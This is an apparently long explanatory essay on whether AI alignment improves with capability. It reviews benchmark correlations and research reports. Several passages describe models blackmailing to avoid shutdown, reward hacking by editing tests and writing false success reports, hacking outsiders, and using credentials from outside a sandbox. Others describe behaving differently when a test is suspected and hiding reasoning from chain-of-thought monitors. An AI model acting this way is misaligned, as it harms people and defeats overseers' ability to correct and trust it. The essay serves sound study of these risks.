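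Pachocki's best example is chain-of-thought monitoring. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI reads this text for signs of bad intentions. It tries not to reward or punish the model for what it writes there, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide them. Reasoning models made this method possible, but Pachocki says it is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down.

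*The Checklist*, an essay about Anthropic's safety plans, argues that the company's safety work depends largely on its access to frontier technology. Anthropic could lose that access by failing to get enough computing power, botching a major pretraining run or missing an important new method. If the essay is right, Joseph's pretraining team makes the safety teams' work possible.

The need for access justifies reaching the frontier more than pushing it forward. A safety team that has the strongest existing model doesn't need a stronger one until it has learned most of what it can from the one it has. It also doesn't need to sell the model. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and at first used it for safety research instead of releasing it. But frontier models have become so expensive that a company can hardly keep building them without customers. Outside researchers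 could also do some of this safety research if companies gave them deep enough access, including permission to retrain the models and examine their inner workings.

### AI that does alignment research

In 2023 OpenAI planned to use AI to help people check the work of more complex models, and later to come up with new ideas for alignment. It has since shown that criticisms written by AI help people notice flaws in a model's answers. Pachocki now describes a more ambitious plan to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment. He says researchers have no satisfactory theory of how behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations, and are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. OpenAI wrote that it believed more intelligence could help align superintelligence, but that "it's not yet proven".

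However, an AI that can do alignment research can probably do capabilities research too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, a commentary named after Pachocki's essay, observes that an automated alignment researcher and an AI that improves itself look like nearly the same technology. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 AI researchers could put 90,000 of them on alignment or 1,000, and under pressure from competitors it might choose the smaller number. The case for building such a system therefore depends on what the company will do with it and on whether people can check its alignment research.

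### What customers will pay for

The participant who gave the chess example also wondered whether alignment was neglected at all, since aligned systems are more useful and AI companies therefore want them. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* likewise tells capabilities researchers that alignment work can make it possible to launch products.

OpenAI, for example, scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the new model was more deceptive about what it had and had not done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. In this case, at least, the same decision was good for both safety and the product.

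But customers can only reject a model for faults that they or the company notice. Nobody wants a coding assistant that lies about which files it changed, but a system that behaves well whenever people can check, and would behave differently if they couldn't, might sell very well. The alignment researcher in the online discussion used slavery as an example, since slave owners profited from people who did not share their goals.

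In a separate exchange, another participant made a stronger form of the market argument. Models sometimes reward hack, which means they earn a high score in a way their developers did not intend. If a company's million AI researchers wrote papers that looked impressive but were wrong, its progress would stall. The company would then have to solve reward hacking to make its models more capable, and the solution might also help with alignment.

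The alignment researcher was not persuaded, because a buyer can often tell whether a job has been done without knowing how it was done. The buyer could give an AI $100,000, wait until it had made $1 billion, spend a year checking that it had broken no laws, and only then reward it. This could train a very capable system that still had the wrong goals, and the method would keep working until the system could seize the reward for itself. The other participant answered that if a system could have seized the reward for a year and didn't, that would be encouraging evidence about alignment. The two disagree mainly about whether companies can train AI to do valuable work by checking only the results.

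Before ChatGPT, many in the field believed that alignment would take care of itself. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers, including Duvenaud. Of these, 92 were chosen from researchers who had submitted papers to two leading conferences in 2021, and the other five were informally recommended experts. Gates asked what they thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates's team then transcribed the interviews and labelled the common responses.

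The researchers were fairly evenly split on whether the argument was valid. Those who rejected it often said that the normal course of AI development would solve the problem. Others who rejected it expected testing to catch failures before release, thought designers would choose better objectives, or said that alignment did not need to be perfect. The team warned that the "normal course" label covered a very mixed set of responses, so the number of researchers given that label doesn't distinguish those who believed customers would force companies to solve alignment from those who thought smarter systems would behave better.

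They may also have been confident because they hadn't thought much about the problem. Only 41% had heard of AI alignment, compared with 76% who had heard of AI safety, and many assumed that companies, governments or somebody else was handling the problem. When Gates's team contacted the participants again five or six months later, 51% reported that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. The sample provides little evidence about frontier companies, since it consisted mostly of conference authors.

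### What the companies have said

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) is the best-known statement of the general idea. It calls it a "false dichotomy" to talk about safety and capabilities separately, because the two "are correlated in many ways". It also makes the argument from access, saying that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

People who quote the passage often leave out the condition that follows, that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase. This condition is weak because if a company goes from one unit of safety progress per ten units of capability progress to two, the ratio doubles, but safety still advances only a fifth as fast as capability. Nobody has such units, and OpenAI acknowledges in its later statement that safety is harder to measure than abilities such as solving maths problems, though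 it still hopes to learn how to improve both "under a unified objective".

OpenAI's leaders now put the point more cautiously. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) does not repeat the remark about a false dichotomy and mentions "technical alignment" as work the company needs to continue. In September, Pachocki still described concrete progress on alignment and monitoring as "very intertwined with general AI progress", but he also warned that alignment may not sufficiently outpace progress in intelligence. He thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Someone can therefore believe that safety and capabilities advance together and still want capabilities to advance more slowly.

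Anthropic has always distinguished alignment from capabilities. In 2023 it divided its research into three areas: "capabilities" meant making models better at any sort of task, "alignment capabilities" meant developing new ways to train them to be helpful, honest and harmless, and "alignment science" meant finding out whether those methods worked. It acknowledged that alignment might turn out to be impossible, in which case its job would be to warn others. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* now lists alignment beside security, safeguards and policy as areas where the company must improve quickly because it expects capabilities to improve rapidly. Anthropic would have little reason to list alignment there if more capable models were automatically aligned.

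Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross after leaving OpenAI. Constellation Research's *Safe Superintelligence Inc. launches* (2024) quotes the founders as saying that they approach safety and capabilities "in tandem", as technical problems. SSI planned to improve capabilities as quickly as it could, on condition that safety "always remains ahead". This condition is much stricter than OpenAI's, because safety has to stay ahead rather than merely catch up. But the founding statement doesn't include a way to tell whether safety is ahead, or a plan for what SSI would do if safety fell behind.

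SSI has kept its research secret, so outsiders can't judge whether it has met its own condition. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia invested in the company and agreed to supply chips that would increase its computing power roughly tenfold. SSI and NVIDIA's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence Inc. and NVIDIA Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* (2026) describes the research as a new direction towards "powerful and robustly aligned" AI, and quotes Sutskever as saying it is worth scaling up. The founders had said their business model would protect them from short-term commercial pressure. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (August 2026), which relies partly on rumour, reports that some investors were by then pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. The experts it cites thought SSI had probably found a way for a model to keep learning after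 training, but they were much less sure that it had built a safer one.

### How training on human feedback blurred the line

Alignment work can be hard to separate from capabilities work. For example, researchers presented reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as an alignment method, and it became one of the main reasons chatbots were usable.

Pretraining produces a model that continues text. If someone asks it how to treat a burn, it may answer, or it may produce more questions about burns, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers usually begin by training it on good answers people have written. They then have the model write several answers to the same question and ask people which they prefer.

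People cannot rate millions of answers, so the developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. It scores each answer. If two answers have scores *a* and *b*, the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead for the first answer gives about 73%. The developers adjust the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

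Finally, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The developers also subtract a penalty from the score when the chatbot drifts too far from the model they started with. Without this penalty, the chatbot can learn to produce strange outputs that score highly but that no person would like, such as one word repeated over and over.

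Suppose people prefer a chatbot answer that admits uncertainty about a drug's dose to one that makes up a dose. Training the chatbot on that preference makes it more honest, which sounds like alignment. If people also prefer code that runs to code that crashes, the same training makes the chatbot better at programming. Both preferences go into one reward model, and the developers cannot sort the resulting changes to the chatbot into alignment and capabilities.

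OpenAI cited its move from the first version of GPT-3 to InstructGPT and ChatGPT as an example of making models "increasingly aligned and steerable". That move also gave the company its most famous product. If Hassabis is right that chatbots turned general models into a commercial contest, a method meant to make AI safer probably helped start that contest.

People disagree about whether RLHF improved capabilities. The participant who gave the chess example had the impression that it had improved them significantly, while the alignment researcher remarked elsewhere that it makes models dumber. Both could be right, since a model may lose a little underlying ability in this training but become far more useful because people can then get it to do what they ask.

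Anthropic argued in 2023 that developing RLHF was safety research. It said that later safety methods had built on RLHF, and that more honest and controllable models are better assistants for alignment researchers. If alignment also makes models more valuable, other developers have a reason to invest in it. These benefits are real, but a critic could accept them all and still think that the harm from a faster AI race outweighs them.

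### Is the distinction real?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks the distinction between alignment and capabilities research is useful to an individual choosing what to research but far too weak to organise a society around. Even people who work on AI safety disagree about which projects count as which, and the same researchers often do both. Ngo expects that a political movement to promote one and prevent the other would lead to counterproductive advocacy and corrupt institutions. He wrote that alignment researchers would never get anything done if they had to prove that their work had no side effects on capabilities, just as renewable-energy researchers would achieve nothing if they could not emit any carbon.

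A rougher test is enough for an individual. The alignment researcher in the earlier discussion suggested avoiding any problem that others will almost certainly solve anyway, because it is straightforward or because nobody can build powerful AI without solving it. This test rules out work on a faster kernel but might allow work on telling whether a model is honest when nobody can check its answers. Someone choosing a problem has to show only that the work would make AI safer and would otherwise go undone, not that it is pure alignment.

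Ngo's opponent in the exchange thought the line could be sharp enough for a whole society to follow. This person used "alignment" to mean the search for a design that most researchers agree is more likely to help us than to kill us, even if the system turns out to be smarter than people. Until they had such a design, researchers would think hard together and not train any model with billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), even if this took decades. However useful RLHF is in a chatbot, by this standard it is clearly not a solution unless it would still work on a superhuman system.

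Ngo replied that the world could not solve alignment without experiments, and compared the plan to asking medieval theologians to work out the laws of physics. He also rejected his opponent's premise that capabilities are the easier problem, since nobody knows this. Another participant pointed out that solving alignment too early does no harm, while gaining capabilities before alignment could be disastrous. Ngo did not dispute this. The participant concluded that advancing capabilities without an outsized benefit to alignment is needlessly risky, and this follows even if nobody can classify every project.

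The opponent's definition makes the concept of alignment much clearer, but it is harder to apply, because no one can yet test a method on a system far smarter than people. Researchers who agree on the definition will still disagree about which methods meet it. The ban on training large models would be much easier to enforce, but it would also stop safety experiments. Aguirre's cap on computing power has the same advantage and defect. A government can measure how much computing a company uses without deciding whether its researchers are working on alignment or capabilities.

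## Does greater capability bring better alignment? The evidence

The claim that smarter models misbehave less is the easiest to test of the five claims people make when they call alignment a capabilities problem. If it is true, a smarter model should be safer than a weaker one even when its developers have done nothing extra to align it. Researchers have mostly tested this by comparing models with different capabilities. A few have kept the model the same and changed its training, which gives better evidence about causes.

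### Safety scores that follow capability

In *Safetywashing*, the broadest comparison, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything besides general ability. The best models at the time were far weaker than they are now.

To measure general ability, the researchers collected 26 chatbots' results on twelve ordinary tests, including school maths, medical questions and common-sense reasoning, and put them on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted total of the twelve results that varies most from model to model, which they called the capabilities score. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation, so models that did well on one test usually did well on the rest. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the stronger models, scored 4.85, and a very small version of Qwen scored −7.56.

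They then ranked the models on each safety benchmark and compared that ranking with the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other. In the table, a higher score on a benchmark always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
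| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on oversight) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats age, gender and racial groups alike | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resists computer-generated attacks on its safeguards | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI (power) | Seeks little power in text adventure games | −46.1% |
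| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Knows little that would help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks closely tracked capability. For comparison, scores on the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. The researchers use "safetywashing" to mean passing off capability gains as safety progress. For example, a company could use more chips to train a larger model, change nothing else, and cite its better TruthfulQA score to claim that it had made AI safer.

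The result can also depend on the choice of metric. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 60% confidence, 60% of them are right. Many researchers measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, where lower is better. Suppose one model always gives 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, while another always gives 99% and is right 95% of the time. Their Brier scores are 0.24 and about 0.05. Only the first model is perfectly calibrated, but the second scores much better because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. Across chatbots, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a metric of calibration alone had a correlation of only 20.1%.

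### What a high correlation shows

A safety benchmark may track capability because it is an ability test with a misleading name, or because the safety property improves as models become more able. Ren and colleagues emphasise the first explanation but allow for the second. They suggest that researchers leave problems of the second kind alone, since larger models will probably have less trouble with them. The capabilities argument is right about these properties. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is more useful and less likely to mislead people, whatever caused the improvement.

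A high score on ETHICS can be poor evidence of alignment because the benchmark tests whether a model can recognise what most people consider wrong, not whether it acts accordingly. The benchmarks for sycophancy and power-seeking test what a model tends to do, and stronger models did worse on both. Ren and colleagues point out this difference between moral knowledge and behaviour but warn against assuming that it holds for benchmarks nobody has checked.

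These figures don't prove that capability caused the change. The developers of the strongest chatbots could usually also afford the most human feedback, which might explain why people preferred their answers. To check this, the researchers repeated parts of the analysis on base models, which have had pretraining but little or no training to behave like an assistant. The correlation was still 64.2% for MT-Bench and 69.7% for TruthfulQA, so extra alignment training is not the whole explanation. For sycophancy it was −65.6%, almost the same as for chatbots, so human feedback can't be the only reason stronger models are more sycophantic. They may be better at working out what people want to hear.

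A correlation between rankings also doesn't show how large the differences are. Scores on MACHIAVELLI, for example, varied little between models. These benchmarks also don't test whether a model would behave differently if it believed nobody was watching, which is the failure many alignment researchers fear most.

### Hard pictures and hostile pictures

In *the special case fallacy*, a short post, Gao argues that making neural networks harder to fool generally makes them less capable. An attacker can often make a network mistake a cat for a lorry by changing a photograph's pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Developers can defend against this by attacking the network during training and teaching it to classify the altered photographs correctly. But Gao says that average and worst-case performance compete for the same resources. For instance, a network that learns to withstand attacks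 may have to ignore faint patterns that an attacker can easily fake, even though they help it classify ordinary photographs.

*Safetywashing* reports a correlation of −41.8% between accuracy on ordinary photographs and resistance to attack, across 63 image classifiers trained for such resistance. The attack altered each pixel's colour values by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. A correlation of this size leaves room for many exceptions, and because the networks also differed in size and design, it doesn't show how much accuracy a particular network loses when its developers harden it. Still, it suggests that better image recognition does not by itself make a classifier resistant to attack.

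The result was the opposite for photographs that just happen to be hard to classify. On a collection of natural pictures that earlier networks had often misclassified, accuracy had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary accuracy. Greater capability helps a network handle inputs that are naturally difficult, but it may not help against an opponent who searches for that network's weak points. Among chatbots, the more capable ones were somewhat worse at resisting three methods of tricking them into giving harmful answers, with correlations between −28% and −43%, though differences in how developers had trained them to refuse may explain part of this.

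Gao attributes the trade-off to superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has room for by letting them overlap. Overlap makes the network more capable on average but lets an attacker exploit the interference between concepts. In work discussed in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. He estimates that about 90% of the neuron directions in one modern language model have one main function. If he is right, the measurements of the trade-off are still valid, but Gao needs another explanation for them.

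### Consistent and inconsistent failures

A model that fails may be pursuing the wrong goal, or it may just be erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two by giving models the same task many times and splitting the error:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures have no pattern.

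Suppose two coding agents work on a task with two automatic tests, each scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Agent A always passes the first test and always fails the second. Agent B passes each test half the time, at random. Both have an average squared error of 0.5. Agent A's average results are 1 and 0, so its squared bias is (0² + 1²)/2 = 0.5, and its variance and incoherence are both 0. Agent B averages 0.5 on each test, so its squared bias and variance are both 0.25, and its incoherence is 0.5.

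Hägele and colleagues ran tasks at least 30 times each on Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models. The tasks included science questions, programming, and questions about AI risk. Failures became less consistent the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. Long attempts at a question were about as accurate as short attempts at the same question, but their failures were much less consistent, so the difficulty of the questions does not fully explain the pattern. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every attempt.

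The larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on every group of questions. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and tended to become less consistent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest was noisy. The team also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they improved faster at heading for the lowest point than at reaching it reliably.

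Incoherence can rise because an agent is getting better. In the coding example, if an agent passes a test with probability p, its error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its incoherence is p. An agent whose pass rate improves from 50% to 90% becomes more incoherent by this measure, although it fails only a fifth as often. This can't explain the result about long attempts, because they were no more accurate than the short ones.

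Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. If so, the classic fear of a superintelligence with the wrong goal is somewhat less likely to come true, but capability still doesn't make AI reliable. The conclusion also stretches the meaning of bias, because a model that always picks the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has a misconception, which isn't evidence about its goals.

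There is also an exception in the paper, when bias comes from developers failing to reward what they wanted. Greater capability may eliminate variance and the bias that comes from a model failing to learn what developers rewarded, but a more capable model will also more reliably do what they rewarded by mistake. This problem hardly arose in the study because its tasks had clear correct answers, but it does arise in much of the work that companies now train models to do.

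### Cheating for a higher score

Suppose a company rewards a coding agent whenever a program passes its tests. A weak agent can only try to fix the program, while a stronger one may notice that it could edit the tests. If the company catches and penalises this, the agent may learn to leave the tests alone, or to cheat in ways the company's checks miss. Reward hacking of this kind requires ability, so there is little reason to expect it to disappear as models become more capable.

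Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes what this looks like in strong models. Some models wrote reports that convinced reviewers the work had succeeded when it hadn't, occasionally even when the reviewer had been told to look for that exact kind of cheating. When an AI set up its own reviewers, its instructions sometimes led to much less critical reviews. The author suspects that training has taught the models a general habit of playing down problems. These are one researcher's observations, with no count of how often each problem occurred. Still, they weaken the argument that customers will force companies to fix such faults, because customers who believe a false report won't know to complain.

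In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people outside the test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that this happened in a small number of runs, and that the agents had internet access to make the test realistic. A weaker model with the same faults could not have done as much harm, so even if stronger models misbehave less often, each failure can be worse.

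People also disagree about what such incidents reveal. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic told Congress that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later backed away from this explanation. A badly configured test can explain why Claude was able to reach real systems, but not why it attacked them.

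### What alignment training teaches

In 2025 Anthropic tested models in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Many models, including Claude, sometimes chose blackmail. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4, one of its most capable models at the time.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the technical account of Anthropic's response, attributes the failure mainly to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training consisted of ordinary chats. This had been enough for a chatbot, but the model could now use tools and act on its own. Its good behaviour did not reliably carry over, so in this case, at least, the model gained a new ability before it had the alignment to go with it.

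The team then experimented on Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved 22% of the time across three kinds of test dilemma. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI doing the right thing in similar dilemmas, which lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this material, it fell to about 1%.

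But the models' behaviour had not generally improved when the researchers tested them in quite different situations. The researchers also trained Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. The AI in these conversations faces no dilemma itself and takes no action, yet this training reduced misbehaviour in the original tests about as much as the earlier training had, with one twenty-eighth of the material. This model also did better on the separate tests.

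These experiments are unusually good evidence because the researchers started from the same model each time. The rate ranged from 22% to about 1% depending on what they taught the model, with no increase in its size or pretraining. Capability still mattered indirectly, since Claude wrote and revised the advice. When the researchers left out the step where Claude rewrote the answers to fit Anthropic's principles, the rate went back up to 19%.

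Another Anthropic project provides similar evidence. Digital Magazin's *Alignment sofort automatisiert* describes an automated system that searched the literature, proposed training methods, tested them and kept those that worked. The system reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour on ten benchmarks without making the models less capable, though success on those benchmarks does not show that the models behave better elsewhere.

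How far such training carries over seems to depend on details that researchers do not yet understand. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models, each on documents about a different statement of how it should behave, and then gave both the same alignment training. The models ended up with different values. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's principles and on stories about admirable AIs, and the benefits survived later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports weaker results from a similar method. The effects of documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason, and documents about well-behaved AI made little difference in realistic tests. The reinforcement learning in Kutasov and colleagues' work at Anthropic was itself meant to make the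 models harmless, which may be why the benefits lasted.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) at Anthropic, wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly. He says attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions that Claude and other systems have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training encouraged it.

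### Fewer violations, more suspicion

Test results for successive Claude models look like a success for alignment. Anthropic put several of them in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) that it had deliberately weakened, and counted how often they used files or credentials from outside it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting* (2026), Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

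But Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment test.

Suppose a model breaks the rules in 40% of the scenarios it believes are real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in a quarter of the scenarios, researchers will measure a rate of 30%. If its successor suspects a test in 95% of them, they will measure 2%, even though it behaves the same way in real work. Nobody has shown that this happened with Mythos 5.2, and suspicion may have had little effect on what it did. Anthropic says the suspicion makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

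*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar, earlier case, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the same work, attributes the drop to the model having become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Lindsey's team responded by altering the model's internal activity to suppress this awareness. Anthropic had also trained Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas much like those in the blackmail tests, and Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5 did. The 0% rate could therefore reflect better values, training on similar dilemmas, or awareness of being tested.

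More capable models can also hide more of what they are doing, intentionally or not. Lindsey writes that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, that many of the properties that make AI monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

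### Why goals might not follow intelligence

One reader of Gao's post thought he had overlooked a better objection, orthogonality, which is Bostrom's name for the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. For example, reversing the sign of the score a chess program tries to maximise would make it play to lose, but it would search just as deeply as before.

Orthogonality refutes the idea that a sufficiently intelligent system must want what we want, but it doesn't show what goals training will produce. Companies don't pick a mind at random from all possible minds, and a model that has learned from human writing may acquire human concerns along with human knowledge. Some people also argue that smarter AI will be more moral because more intelligent people tend to be more cooperative. But people share social emotions and depend on one another, which may not be true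 of an AI system.

Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a stronger claim, that capabilities will generalise further than alignment. His main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on more copies of their genes, but humans evolved hunger and sexual desire, which served that end well enough, rather than the goal of spreading their genes. When they became intelligent enough to understand genetics, they invented condoms and went on enjoying good food instead of adopting that goal. Their abilities worked far beyond the conditions in which they evolved, but the link between their desires and genetic success broke.

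Soares thinks AI training will have the same result. There is only one way to be right about the world, so very different tasks teach the same lessons about accurate thinking, and a system that gets them wrong does worse. But a system could have many different goals, and no comparable pressure pushes it towards the ones people want, so he calls its goals a "free parameter". Greater ability may also undo earlier alignment. A system that has learned to accept being shut down may, once it can plan well enough, realise that a shutdown would stop it from achieving its goals. He expects this to happen during a sudden jump in general ability, which he calls a "sharp left turn".

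The comparison with evolution is limited because developers can, to some extent, foresee problems, look inside a model and change their methods, as Soares acknowledges. Natural selection couldn't do any of these. Claude 4's behavior supports part of his argument, because chat training did not keep the model aligned once it could act. But Anthropic's researchers noticed the failure and found training that helped even in situations unlike the training examples.

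Soares would not find this very reassuring. He predicted that models would improve on measures of alignment before the sharp left turn, creating a false sense of security. He regards skill at answering moral questions, which is roughly what ETHICS measures, as almost no evidence either way. He also admits that sceptics may see nothing that changes their minds until it is too late, which makes his theory hard to test. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could persuade him he is wrong, as might AI passing certain levels of ability without the turn, but he cannot specify those levels in advance.

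### The dispute over whether alignment is nearly solved

Some researchers think the evidence now weighs against this kind of pessimism. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress.

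They are optimistic partly because of pretraining. In the 2010s many researchers expected advanced AI to learn by trial and error in simulated worlds, as game-playing programs did, and nobody knew how to teach such a system human values. Language models instead learn a lot about those values from text. Garriga-Alonso also argues that companies don't have to get alignment right the first time, because progress has been smooth. A new model is therefore unlikely to be so far ahead of everything else that it could take over, and developers can learn from its mistakes. Dalrymple is hopeful about using weaker, trusted models to supervise stronger ones, which has worked better than Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, expected.

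The argument from pretraining is the only one in which capabilities work itself improves alignment. The argument that people will learn from mistakes depends on progress being gradual enough for them to find and fix problems, so faster capabilities work could undermine it.

Other researchers accept much of this and still think the hardest part lies ahead. Leike, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, says the field is working "on easy mode" because models aren't yet superhuman, and Hubinger agrees that supervising systems smarter than people is the crucial problem. Greenblatt expects much of today's approach to break down once AI surpasses people, but he thinks effort makes a large difference. He has written that serious investment and international coordination could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. Stuart Russell, a leading AI professor, thinks aligned AI is possible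 but that companies won't make AI safe enough without regulation.

These remarks came before the hacking incidents of summer 2026, after which optimism became harder to defend. In December AISI wrote that alignment is not solved. *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post about research priorities, says that even people who like current methods usually expect them to fail once humans can't recognise malicious behaviour when someone points it out. It adds that these methods might all fail before AI is broadly superhuman.

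In his November essay, Amodei takes a middle position, writing that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. Mowshowitz calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment, meaning that careful work with known methods will be enough. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that they will do the same for superintelligence.

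Anthropic's decisions that month suggest that it does not expect stronger models to align themselves. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety projects, mostly from teams working on pretraining, reinforcement learning and running its models, and was moving more than 100 others. If ordinary capabilities work were the best way to improve alignment, the company would have had little reason to move people off it.

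### Which failures shrink

Failures caused by ignorance or misunderstanding are less common in more capable models. These models repeat fewer misconceptions, handle difficult inputs better and give answers that people prefer. Random mistakes also become rarer, although they still make up many of the remaining failures on long, difficult tasks.

Failures that require skill do not shrink in the same way as models become more capable, and some get worse. Stronger models have been better at flattering users and have contained more information that could help someone make a weapon. They can find more ways to game a reward, recognise more of the tests they are given, and solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning. Models have also not become more resistant to deliberate attack as their general ability has improved.

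Whether a model misbehaves when it could get away with it seems to depend more on its training than on its ability. Greater ability helps a conscientious employee make fewer mistakes, but it also helps an embezzler avoid getting caught.

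## Does the argument justify capabilities work?

Even if the next model will make fewer harmful mistakes because it is smarter, it doesn't follow that speeding up its training is safety work. The same effort also brings forward models that can do more damage.

### Ladders and the moon

The shortest argument for capabilities work is that being safe is one way of being capable, so making AI more capable must help. In *the special case fallacy*, Gao compares this to building ladders to reach the moon. Going to the moon is one way of getting far from the earth, and climbing a ladder does take a person a little farther away, but that doesn't make building ladders a sensible way to get to the moon.

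The analogy shows that the inference is invalid, though the conclusion could still be true for other reasons. Better metals, for instance, improved both ladders and rockets. Whether pretraining is more like building ladders or improving metals depends on which failure the engineer is worried about. A stronger model is progress if she is worried about models repeating medical myths, but teaching a model more medicine doesn't help if she is worried that it behaves well only while someone is watching.

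One reader of Gao's post replied that alignment research should nonetheless look far more like capabilities research than it does now, but called the view behind this "very unpopular" and did not explain it. The reply makes sense as advice about method. Capabilities researchers run many experiments, measure the results and scale up whatever works. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) recommends something similar. It argues that researchers need ways to turn more computing power into better honesty, monitoring and obedience to instructions, and that developing them will take many rounds of experiments rather than one clever idea.

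This may well be right, but it doesn't justify the engineer's capabilities work, because using a field's methods is different from advancing its results. If alignment needs people who are good at large experiments, that is a reason for her to change teams.

### Two speeds

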